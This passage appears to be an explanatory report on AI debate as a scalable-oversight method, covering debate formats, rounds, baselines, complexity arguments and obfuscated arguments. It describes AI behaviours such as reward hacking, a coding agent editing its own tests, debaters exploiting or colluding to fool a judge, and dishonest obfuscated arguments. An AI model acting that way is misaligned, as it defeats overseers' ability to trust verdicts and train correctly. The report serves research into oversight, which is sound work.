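# Multi-round AI debate as an oversight method, and its measured effect on accuracy

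## What is AI debate for, and who takes part?

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which side is right. The debaters know more than the judge or reason better, and the hope is that their argument will reveal what the judge could not have found alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then researchers at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several proposed methods for scalable oversight, which means enabling a weaker supervisor to judge or train a stronger AI system correctly.

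### The supervision problem

Suppose an AI system has written a 40,000-line program that moves a hospital's patient records into a new database, and one person has to accept or reject it. The person can run the program on some sample records, read the system's own summary and look through a few hundred lines. These checks could all miss a line that drops the allergy list of every patient whose surname contains an apostrophe. A more diligent reviewer would not help much, because there is too much code to read and parts of it may use techniques the reviewer has never learned.

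Irving and colleagues distinguish three kinds of task. People can demonstrate some tasks, and a system can learn these by imitation. There are others that people can't do themselves but can still judge, such as whether a robot has landed a backflip. In the hardest cases, people can't recognise a good performance either. Their example is a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, where one debater claims that the first mistake is on page 1729. Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the more everyday example of a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who doesn't understand the science can't give good feedback on it.

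Wrongly accepting the program is bad for the hospital, but the larger worry is that such verdicts also shape the next version of the system. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Where no automatic test exists, the scores come from people or another language model, and training responds only to those scores. If the reviewer accepts the hospital program as readily with the bug as without it, training does nothing to discourage the bug, and it strongly encourages confident summaries and tidy comments if they make acceptance more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when human raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches models to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

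A model can learn to exploit a judge's systematic mistakes, such as a preference for long answers, whereas random mistakes mostly add noise that averages out over many examples. Machine-learning researchers call this exploitation reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that tend to earn more reward than they should. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the variant in which a language model does the scoring.) For debate, this report uses the narrower term judge exploitation, which means winning verdicts through the judge's errors rather than by being right.

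Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post on their Google DeepMind team's blog with the same title as the paper, observe that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. In their example, a coding agent might discover that it can edit the tests meant to check its work. If that earns reward often enough, the agent could pick up a general habit of acting as though the ends justify the means. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that accepting a bad answer does more harm in training than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward.

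### Debaters, judge and verdict

Debate tries to fix this by rewarding a second system for finding the bug. In the simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making statements. The judge then reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. In the hospital case, one debater would submit the program and the other would point to line 31,207 and describe a patient named O'Brien. The judge could then examine that one line instead of all 40,000. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short announcement of the proposal, Amodei and Irving compare the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any particular setting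 is an empirical question, and they offer only some early evidence and an analogy from the theory of computation.

The two debaters should be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent could not expose. For this reason, one model usually plays both parts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debate as two copies of a model defending alternative answers before a human or a weaker, trusted model. The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues has a human judge, but they expected human time to run short and suggested training models to predict what human judges would say. Brown-Cohen and Kenton have a language model do all the judging, while people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

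Debates also differ in who chooses the answers. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters may argue for any answer, including the same one. Many later experimenters have used assigned-side debate, telling each debater which of two answers to defend, so that one has to argue for something false. Others use proposer-critic debate, in which one model, the proposer, gives its own answer and a second model assesses or attacks it, as in the hospital example.

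A debate's verdict can serve two purposes, and much confusion about debate comes from conflating them. The first is to help someone answer a question now. A person deciding about the hospital program could have two models argue over it, read the exchange and make up their mind. The second is to provide a reward signal in training. Developers stage debates over many practice problems and adjust the debaters toward whatever wins. After training, developers can drop the debate. Irving and colleagues note that at test time it is enough to stop once the agents have stated their answers, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only the proposer's first response at deployment. For Brown-Cohen and Kenton, it also matters little whether the critic is honest. They picture the critic as a highly motivated defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible against the solution, whether or not it is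 sound, and they care about how this affects the proposer.

Debate demands more of the judge when it is used for training, because the debaters change in response to every verdict and will tend to exploit more heavily any weakness in the judge that helps them win. When a person only consults a debate, the debaters haven't been tuned to win that person's vote. Both uses assume that the debaters are trying to beat each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two already misaligned systems could collude to fool the judge, which is one reason they want to start debate training early, on models that don't yet collude.

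The 2018 proposal was about training, but most of the experiments that followed tested only whether a debate helps a judge answer questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) prompted existing large language models (LLMs) to debate, without training them to, and treated the results as a proxy for what training might do. They note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once debaters have finished training against the judge's signal. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) lists five debate studies from 2023 and 2024 that measured debate by its effect on the judge's accuracy. Two of the five, including the self-play paper, trained their debaters. The research group Arcadia Alignment wrote in 2026 that public experiments still mostly treat debate as an aid to evaluation and that work on debate as a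 training reward is limited.

### What experimenters compare debate with

A judge who answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly after reading debates may have already known those answers. Every experiment therefore needs a baseline, and three are common in this literature.

In direct answering, the judge answers the question with no help from the stronger models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) treat this as the level that an oversight method should ideally beat, because otherwise the method has added nothing to the judge's own opinion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate, so that each judge serves as their own baseline. Elasky and colleagues use the term "Direct QA" for a different test, in which the judge model solves the whole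 problem from scratch, to show how hard the problem is. Their closest match to an unaided judge is one who sees the problem and the proposer's answer but no arguments about it.

In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and in most versions the judge can ask it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2023 and randomly assigned the consultant the right or wrong answer. They also doubled its length limit so that the judge would have as much argument to read per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the judge has no reason to trust the lone adviser, who argues for a falsehood half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede in the 2024 study that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat because the consultant is forced to defend wrong answers so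 often.

In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chose itself. This is closer to what happens when somebody asks an AI system a question and gets an answer with reasons. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 90%. The same judge scores 50% when a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, so a debate result that looks impressive against one baseline can look poor against the other. Elasky and colleagues chose open consultancy as their main comparison because it lacks a critic but doesn't force anyone to argue for an answer they would reject.

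### Two ways for a judge to be weaker

Debate is for situations in which the debaters can reason better than the judge. In 2018 that was hard to arrange because AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters more information than the judge instead. In this hidden-evidence set-up, the experimenter shows a text or an image to the debaters but not to the judge, who learns about it only through what the debaters say and reveal.

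Debates about text usually use QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected its 6,737 four-option questions from writers who had read each text in full. The texts are in English, average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and are mostly science-fiction stories. About half the questions are hard enough that most readers with only 45 seconds to search the text get them wrong. Michael and colleagues cut the four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and let the debaters show the judge short quotations that software had verified as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also withholds the story from the judge, and uses "naive" for a judge who gets no help from the experts either. Fiction is suitable because a judge is unlikely to know the plot of an obscure story beforehand.

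The other way is to choose a less able judge and let the judge see everything. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 with questions in mathematics, logic and science, using a strong model as debater and, in most pairings, a weaker one as judge. Elasky and colleagues did it with competitive programming and abstract grid puzzles. Carro and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments before weaker models and before people with no expertise in the subject. They used benchmark rankings to determine which models were weaker, and they acknowledge the limits of that measure. The two set-ups overlap a little when the judges are human, since a layperson lacks facts about an obscure technology as well as skill in reasoning about it, even though nobody has hidden a document.

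This difference affects what a successful debate would mean. When a debater quotes the decisive sentence of a hidden story, the judge gains a fact and may need to do little more than read it. When the dispute is over a step in a proof the judge can already see, the judge has to follow the reasoning about that step. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that the long-run gap between people and very capable AI is likely to include mathematical and logical reasoning and creativity, as well as knowledge. The hospital program is mostly a case of reasoning, since the reviewer can already see every line and that isn't enough to solve the problem.

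### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the true answer. Proposer accuracy is the share of a proposer's own answers that are correct, regardless of the judge's verdicts. Suppose a proposer writes 100 programs, of which 70 work. A judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. If a critic helps the judge accept 65 of the working programs and reject 25 of the 30 broken ones, judge accuracy rises to 90%. Proposer accuracy is still 70% because the programs haven't changed.

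Then suppose the developers train both models on the judge's verdicts. The proposer improves, and 85 of its next 100 programs work. But the critic has learned to criticize every program in alarming language, and the judge rejects all 15 broken programs along with 40 of the good ones. Judge accuracy has fallen to 60% while proposer accuracy has risen to 85%. This is a bad result for someone who needs advice about a particular program now, but it might satisfy someone who only wants a model that writes working programs, at least while the improvement lasts.

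Arcadia Alignment therefore judges training by proposer accuracy. In his 2024 talk, Michael likewise said that research so far had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, while the goal was to train more accurate models. An assigned-side debate can't measure proposer accuracy directly, because the experimenter picks the answers and there is no proposer to score. Measuring either supervisor or proposer accuracy also requires an answer key, so Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics problems in 2026. They kept the correct answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure its effect. The hospital has no answer key for its 40,000 lines.

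## How does a multi-round debate differ from a single round?

In a single-round debate, the judge reads only the opening arguments, while in a multi-round debate the debaters also answer each other's earlier arguments before the verdict. A turn is one speech by one debater, and a round is a stage in which each debater speaks once. A proposer's answer counts as its first turn, so an answer followed by one critique is a single round, even though the critic reads the answer first.

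### One question in four formats

The hospital program is too long to follow speech by speech, so a one-line program will serve as the example. It reports a leap year whenever the year it receives divides evenly by 4. A note above the code limits the input to whole numbers from 1901 to 2099. The question is whether the program gives the right result for every allowed input, and it does. Century years are leap years only if they divide evenly by 400, so the program would be wrong about 1900 and 2100, but the only century year in its range is 2000, which is a leap year. Suppose the judge can see the program and the note but only half remembers the rule about centuries.

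With an answer only, the proposer reads the question, the program and the note, reasons in private, and writes that the program is correct because every fourth year in the range is a leap year. The judge reads this and accepts or rejects it. Nobody has looked for a fault. (When the debaters are language models, experimenters usually let them think in a scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent can see. This holds for the other formats too.)

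A critic then gives one critique. It sees the question, the program, the note and the proposer's visible answer, and objects that the program wrongly calls 1900 a leap year. The objection is true but irrelevant, since 1900 is outside the allowed range. The judge reads the answer and the objection together and has to notice without help that the objection is irrelevant.

If the format also includes a rebuttal, the proposer reads the critique and replies that the note rules out 1900. The critic can't respond. The judge reads all three texts and then decides.

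In a three-round debate with assigned sides, the experimenter tells one debater, Alice, to defend "yes" and the other, Bob, to defend "no". In round one they write at the same time, without seeing each other's speech. Alice argues that every fourth year in the range is a leap year, and Bob argues that century years break the pattern. Both read the two openings before round two. Alice replies that 2000 is the only century year allowed and that it divides by 400. Bob, who hasn't seen that reply, offers 1900 as his counterexample. Both read all four speeches before round three. Alice points to the note, while Bob drops 1900 and falsely insists that 2000 was an exception as well. Alice can't answer him, so her round-two remark about 400 is the judge's only rebuttal to his claim. The judge reads the six speeches in order and gives a verdict.

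### Speaking order and the last word

Irving and colleagues had the two debaters alternate, but recognised that going first or second might be an advantage. They suggested three remedies. The debaters could speak simultaneously, which is fair but might make the game noisier or harder to learn. They could debate twice with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's reading. Or the judge could give one side a head start, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points. This would require the judge to score debates on a scale, and Irving and colleagues weren't sure how to ask for such scores.

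Simultaneous speeches became the usual choice for assigned-side debates between language models, but they prevent a debater from answering its opponent until the next round. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* gives this as a reason for running three rounds. A debater can criticise its opponent in round two and defend itself in round three, while a shorter debate allows too little interaction. Sequential speeches allow a reply within the same round, but the second speaker can then rebut the first speaker's final argument without facing a rebuttal in return. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared the two arrangements and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. However, they only prompted their debaters and did not train them to win, so the debaters had no chance to learn how to exploit an unanswered speech.

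Michael and colleagues had debaters write their openings simultaneously and then take turns. The researchers withheld new speeches from the judge until both debaters had submitted theirs, because the debater defending the wrong answer often took longer and the judge could have used the delay to guess which answer was wrong.

Proposer-critic debates usually run in sequence, at least at first, because a critic needs an answer to criticise. This means one side speaks last. With a single critique, that side is the critic, and a judge who overlooks the note about allowed years will reject a correct program. A rebuttal lets the proposer answer the objection about 1900, but then the proposer's own claims go unanswered. If the note had allowed 1900, the proposer could have misdescribed it in the rebuttal, and the critic could not have corrected the error. A fourth turn lets the critic speak last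 again, and it can now make the false claim about 2000. Each added turn only shifts this advantage to the other side, and a critic in training can learn to save its harshest claim for the end. If both sides give their closing speeches simultaneously, the speeches still go unanswered, but neither side gains from the order.

Speaking last gives a debater less of an advantage if earlier rounds have already covered the arguments. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge's opinion to be settled by the final statement, and they proposed checking this by asking the judge for an opinion at several points. If the judge is still switching sides after every speech at the end, the debate isn't working.

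Simultaneous speeches don't remove position bias, the tendency of some language models to favour whichever answer carries a particular label or comes in a particular place, because one debater's text still has to appear first on the page. *Persuasive LLMs* had the judge read every debate twice, with the answers' positions swapped. In some cases GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, reversed its verdict and was more than 98% confident both times. Kenton and colleagues objected in 2024 that swapping doubles the amount of judging. They saw position bias too, but swapping made no significant difference to average accuracy in their tests, so they concluded that randomising which answer comes first was enough. That seems right for an average over many questions, but randomising doesn't correct the bias in any single verdict, so somebody relying on one debate would still have reason to swap.

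### Assigned or chosen sides

Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and, if the experimenter randomises who gets the right answer, prevents a judge from doing well just by trusting the debater who speaks first. But one debater has to argue for something false, and chat models, which are trained to be honest, often concede. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* explains why this ruins a test. If the debater with the wrong answer always conceded, the judge would score 100%, but the method would be useless on questions that neither people nor the model could answer. The study used tempting wrong answers to make concessions rarer. It also gave both debaters the same instructions apart from the answer to defend, because a special prompt for the debater with the wrong answer would have encouraged more concessions and might have given the judge a clue.

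When debaters choose their own sides, neither has to lie, but they may agree and leave the judge with nothing to compare. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tried a compromise called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given by itself and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose too, by having it read the proposer's answer and declare whether it agrees. Neither side can switch later, and both can win or both can lose.

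The critic's rewards may matter more than its instructions here. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for eight independent verdicts on each debate. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They wrote one prompt telling the critic to confirm correct solutions and another telling it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Under either prompt, a critic that honestly confirms that the leap-year program works gives up reward.

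### Word limits and quotations

Language-model judges tend to prefer longer arguments, even when those arguments are worse. *Persuasive LLMs* ran a tournament between debaters writing about 100, 200 or 300 words, and those who wrote more won more often. It then rejected arguments outside 70 to 150 words, which capped a three-round transcript at 900 words. Consultants again got twice the limit.

When Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of critiques in early training runs of their 2026 experiments, the critic wrote more and more and was soon winning on almost every problem. They then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, penalized the models for going over, and left the proposer's solution unlimited. They concede that a critic with 150 words sometimes can't explain a subtle error clearly enough to help the judge. Irving and colleagues favored short statements for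 a different reason. They thought a very capable system might be able to manipulate a person through text, but probably not in one sentence, so the opponent would have time to point out what was happening.

Verified quotations guard against made-up evidence. If the judge can't see the story under discussion, a debater can invent a plot in which its answer is right. Irving and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a coin toss, where debating whether the coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals it. In the *Persuasive LLMs* set-up, software checks whether each quotation exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels it verified or unverified. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations, but some model judges believed unverified ones anyway. The software also checks only the wording, so a debater can still build a misleading case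 from genuine sentences, and the opponent has to quote what was left out.

The leap-year debate needs no such check because the judge can read the note. A comparable tool would run the program on an input and attach the result. This would show what the program returns for 2000, but not whether 2000 was a leap year.

### Questions from the judge, and when to stop

Debaters can spend several rounds on a point the judge has already settled, so Michael and colleagues gave the judge a turn in every round. The judge could ask questions or say what still needed explaining, and reported a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see. Later studies found little benefit from letting the judge ask questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports the same accuracy for human judges with and without questions, and lower accuracy when a language model asked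 the questions. Elasky and colleagues saw no significant effect in preliminary runs and dropped the questions.

Michael and colleagues also let the judge decide when to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each decision to continue. A judge who gave the right answer 80% would gain from another round only if it raised that probability above about 83%. They added the penalty because an endless debate could reveal the whole story, and the judge would then no longer be a non-expert. Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average.

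The weakness of this arrangement is that judges stop too soon. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing sides. These figures are rough because they come from only about two dozen errors, but Irving and colleagues had predicted the problem. In their example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday. Bali sounds better than Alaska until the judge hears that a passport won't arrive in time, but a two-week express service then removes that obstacle. A judge who stops as soon as they feel sure could stop at any of these points. Irving and colleagues would rather the debate continue until one debater resigns because they have nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind.

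Most experimenters fix the number of rounds. This prevents early stopping and makes transcripts comparable, but it also leads to some pointless speeches and some unfinished arguments. *Persuasive LLMs* surveyed 16 of its human judges. None said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful.

### What the labels mean in turns

Papers can use the same word, such as "turn", to mean different things. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debates of one and three "turns", by which they meant rounds of two speeches, so the debates had two and six speeches. In their 2026 labels, each letter is one speech, A by the proposer and B by the critic. PCD stands for propose-critique-decide, and the number after it is how many speeches come before the judge decides.

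| Label | Speeches, in order | Turns | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; openings-only consultancy | Answer | 1 | Proposer |
| AB; PCD-2 | Answer, critique | 2 | Critic |
| Openings-only debate (Elasky and colleagues) | Answer, critic's agreement or disagreement | 2 | Critic |
| One-round assigned-side debate | Two openings | 2 | Both, if simultaneous |
| ABA | Answer, critique, rebuttal | 3 | Proposer |
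| PCD-4 | Answer, critique, rebuttal, critic's reply | 4 | Critic |
| Full proposer-critic debate (Elasky and colleagues) | Answer, critic's agreement or disagreement, two rounds of simultaneous speeches | 6 | Both |
| Three-round assigned-side debate | Three speeches from each side | 6 | Both if simultaneous, otherwise the second speaker |
| Judge-stopped debate (Michael and colleagues) | Two openings, then alternating speeches | About 5.4 on average, plus the judge's own | Both after one round, later the second debater |

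All the two-turn formats are single-round debates. Formats with the same number of turns can still differ in other ways. Both six-turn formats can end with simultaneous speeches, but one begins with a proposer's own solution, while the other begins with two advocates for answers that someone else chose.

### What another round costs

In an assigned-side debate, each extra round requires at least two more calls to the debater model, one per speech. If speeches are limited to 150 words each, the judge has up to 300 more words to read, which takes a person a little over a minute. The number of judge calls stays the same if the judge decides only at the end. Swapping the answers' positions doubles the judge calls and the judge's reading, and letting the judge ask questions adds about one call per round.

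The debaters' reading grows faster than the judge's, because each debater rereads the whole transcript before speaking. Over *n* simultaneous rounds, the judge reads 2*n* speeches, while the two debaters together read 2*n*(*n* − 1). For three rounds that is 6 speeches for the judge and 12 for the debaters, and for six rounds it is 12 and 60. If the speeches are short, this is still little text compared with the source material. A typical QuALITY story in the *Persuasive LLMs* experiments is about 7,000 tokens long, and both debaters need it for every speech. Unless the software can reuse its earlier processing, each extra round means processing roughly 14,000 tokens of story to produce at most 300 words of argument.

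Selecting the best of many drafts multiplies the computation each round needs. In its strongest setting, that study chose each speech from 16 candidates and generated three drafts per candidate so that enough would be the right length. One round therefore required 96 drafts and 32 persuasiveness ratings.

Proposer-critic debates can grow by one speech at a time. Going from AB to ABA adds one debater call and up to 150 words for the judge to read. With eight verdicts per debate, as in the 2026 training experiments, the judge model processes those words eight times, for a total of up to 1,200 extra words per debate. Sequential speeches also take longer to produce than simultaneous ones, which can be generated in parallel, because the critic has to wait for the answer and the proposer for the critique.

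## Why might more rounds help a weaker judge?

The main argument for extra rounds is that each reply can narrow the dispute, until the judge only has to check one small claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a code review. One debater submits a large change to a program, and a second debater, the critic, replies that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The critic then disputes a single step, which calls a library function, and the first debater cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge can quickly look up the version without understanding the rest of the code. If the debate had ended after the first critique, the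 judge would have had to work out the function's value alone.

### One path through 10,000 claims

Suppose Alice claims that the hospital program moves every record correctly. She splits this into ten smaller claims, all of which must be true for the program to work, and Bob picks the one he says is false. Alice then splits that claim into ten, and they continue for four rounds in total. Splitting every claim this way would produce 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 smallest claims, each covering about four lines of code. Each round cuts the number in dispute by a factor of ten, to 1,000, then 100, then 10, then one. The judge reads four lists of ten claims, checks that each list would establish the claim it was split from, and checks the one smallest claim still in dispute.

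If Alice's original claim is false, at least one of its ten parts is false, so Bob always has a false part to pick. If the claim is true, any part Bob disputes will be true. Checking one path therefore gives the same verdict as checking all 10,000 claims, as long as Bob can tell which part is false.

Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best first move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but an amateur can watch two professionals play one game, see who wins, and conclude that the winner is probably stronger. A debate that follows only one path needs some rules that human debaters might find odd. A debater who switches to a new argument loses, because switching concedes that the old one failed. A debater can also win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent made several others. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will instead side with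 a debater who made one emotionally convincing point, even after the opponent has shown that another of that debater's points was misleading.

### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues make the argument precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. *H* must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

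A judge who hears no statements can solve the problems in the class P, those a polynomial-time algorithm can solve alone. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can also handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find, such as a large sudoku. If Bob may reply, the question becomes whether Alice has a statement that survives every reply he could make. Choosing the best holiday destination has this form, since Alice needs to name a place that Bob can't beat. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) to the formula that describes the problem.

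| Turns before the verdict | The answer is yes if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Second level of the "polynomial hierarchy" |
| A fixed number *n* | ∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Level *n* of the hierarchy |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | The same, with more turns | PSPACE |

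PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of the paper's examples is counting the primes below a large number. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She also has to say how many are below 500,000, and this fixes her count for the upper half. At least one of the two counts is wrong, so Bob points to a wrong one and Alice splits that range in half. Each round halves the range, so doubling the original range would add only one round. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

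Theorists believe, but have not proved, that each class in the table contains problems that the classes above it do not. If so, extra turns make the idealised judge more powerful. But a debate with a fixed number of rounds, such as three, can only reach a fixed level of the hierarchy, however capable the debaters are. To reach PSPACE, the number of rounds must grow with the length of the question.

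The result also assumes that both debaters always make the best possible move, however much computation it takes to find, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, weak supervision need not limit what a system can learn to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds a condition that it credits to Irving and Askell: debate amplifies a judge's abilities only if they are already above some minimum level. In the prime-counting debate, a judge who couldn't test a number for primality would gain nothing from the 20 rounds.

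### The digit-image experiment

The one formal experiment in the 2018 paper was much simpler than these recursive debates. Irving and colleagues showed two debaters, but not the judge, images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each image, one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time, up to a total of 4 or 6, and could not lie about a pixel. The judge was an image classifier trained beforehand to recognise digits from the same number of random inked pixels.

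| How the judge's pixels were chosen | Accuracy with 4 pixels | Accuracy with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| By debate, with the liar free to change its answer | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| By debate, with the liar committed to one false digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

When the liar had to commit to a digit, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for honesty only if the honest debater won all nine. The honest debater did so well because it knew which digit to rule out and could reveal pixels that fit the true digit but not the false one. Most of the successful lies claimed an 8 or a 9. The researchers attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so nobody could rule out an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

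The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage when both sides play very well. The debaters searched through 10,000 simulated continuations before each move and could consult the judge's scoring during the search. It is weaker evidence about extra rounds, because going from 4 to 6 pixels added turns but also showed the judge more of the image, and the researchers used a different judge for each number. Part of the gain over random pixels may also have come from having someone who had seen the image choose them, and the study did not include a lone advocate for comparison.

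An informal game between people was closer to the idea of narrowing a disagreement. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, argued about it in words, and could each reveal one pixel. In the paper's illustration, Alice says that one spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below it. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in this game, but they did not test this formally.

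### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers imposed a recursive structure. Each debater stated a set of claims, the other could object, and the next round dealt with only one objection. Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers proposed cross-examination, which saves a copy of the debater at the time of each statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. In theory, this expands the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs can be exponentially long.

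These changes left a harder problem unsolved. Suppose exactly one of Alice's 10,000 claims about the hospital program is false and neither debater can find it. Bob may be certain the program is broken, perhaps because two records vanished in a trial run, but at each level he can only guess which of the ten parts contains the fault. His four guesses lead to the false claim in one debate out of 10,000. Otherwise, the judge checks a true claim and Alice wins. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The judge can't believe Bob just because he says there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a program that works.

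Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody has publicly factored. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by running a standard test and proving that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but a debater who could always identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the judge might recognise that finding factors is much harder than checking a short proof. They were more worried about the physics questions, where they could build obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones.

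A dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue for the subclaim, use it to support the answer, and repeat. Eventually they are either defending something true or have accumulated enough false assumptions to prove anything. Honest arguments were no easier to judge. Two honest argument trees had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a small claim to side with the honest debater.

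Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can't rely on debaters to find flaws in large arguments. If so, judges should trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose any fatal problem. That is the case when the argument is short or stays valid unless it has many flaws. That standard excludes much of what a capable model might know, since an expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write a proof that a layperson could follow.

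### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to drop the recursion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For the hospital program, Alice would write out all 10,000 claims. Bob would go through them, predict what a human judge would say about each, and point to the false one. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, so training a model to write long legal contracts might only require people to read a few sentences of each.

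This debate has a single round if rounds are counted in speeches. Extra rounds aren't necessary if Alice can write everything down and Bob can check all of it. When they can't, recursion is useful because they don't have to write out the branches that nobody disputes.

Human judgements also vary from person to person, and small errors in predicting them can add up. The conference version of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) deals with this by requiring that the final result not be too sensitive to them. Its example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice predicts that three-quarters of people would say a certain study has a clear flaw, Bob challenges her, and human raters read the study. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The method also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately and that a complete argument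 exists in steps people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to write, even when the reasoning an AI system could follow is short. The debaters then need recursion again, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the recursion but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses which part to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong he is, and she loses reward if she gets the direction wrong.

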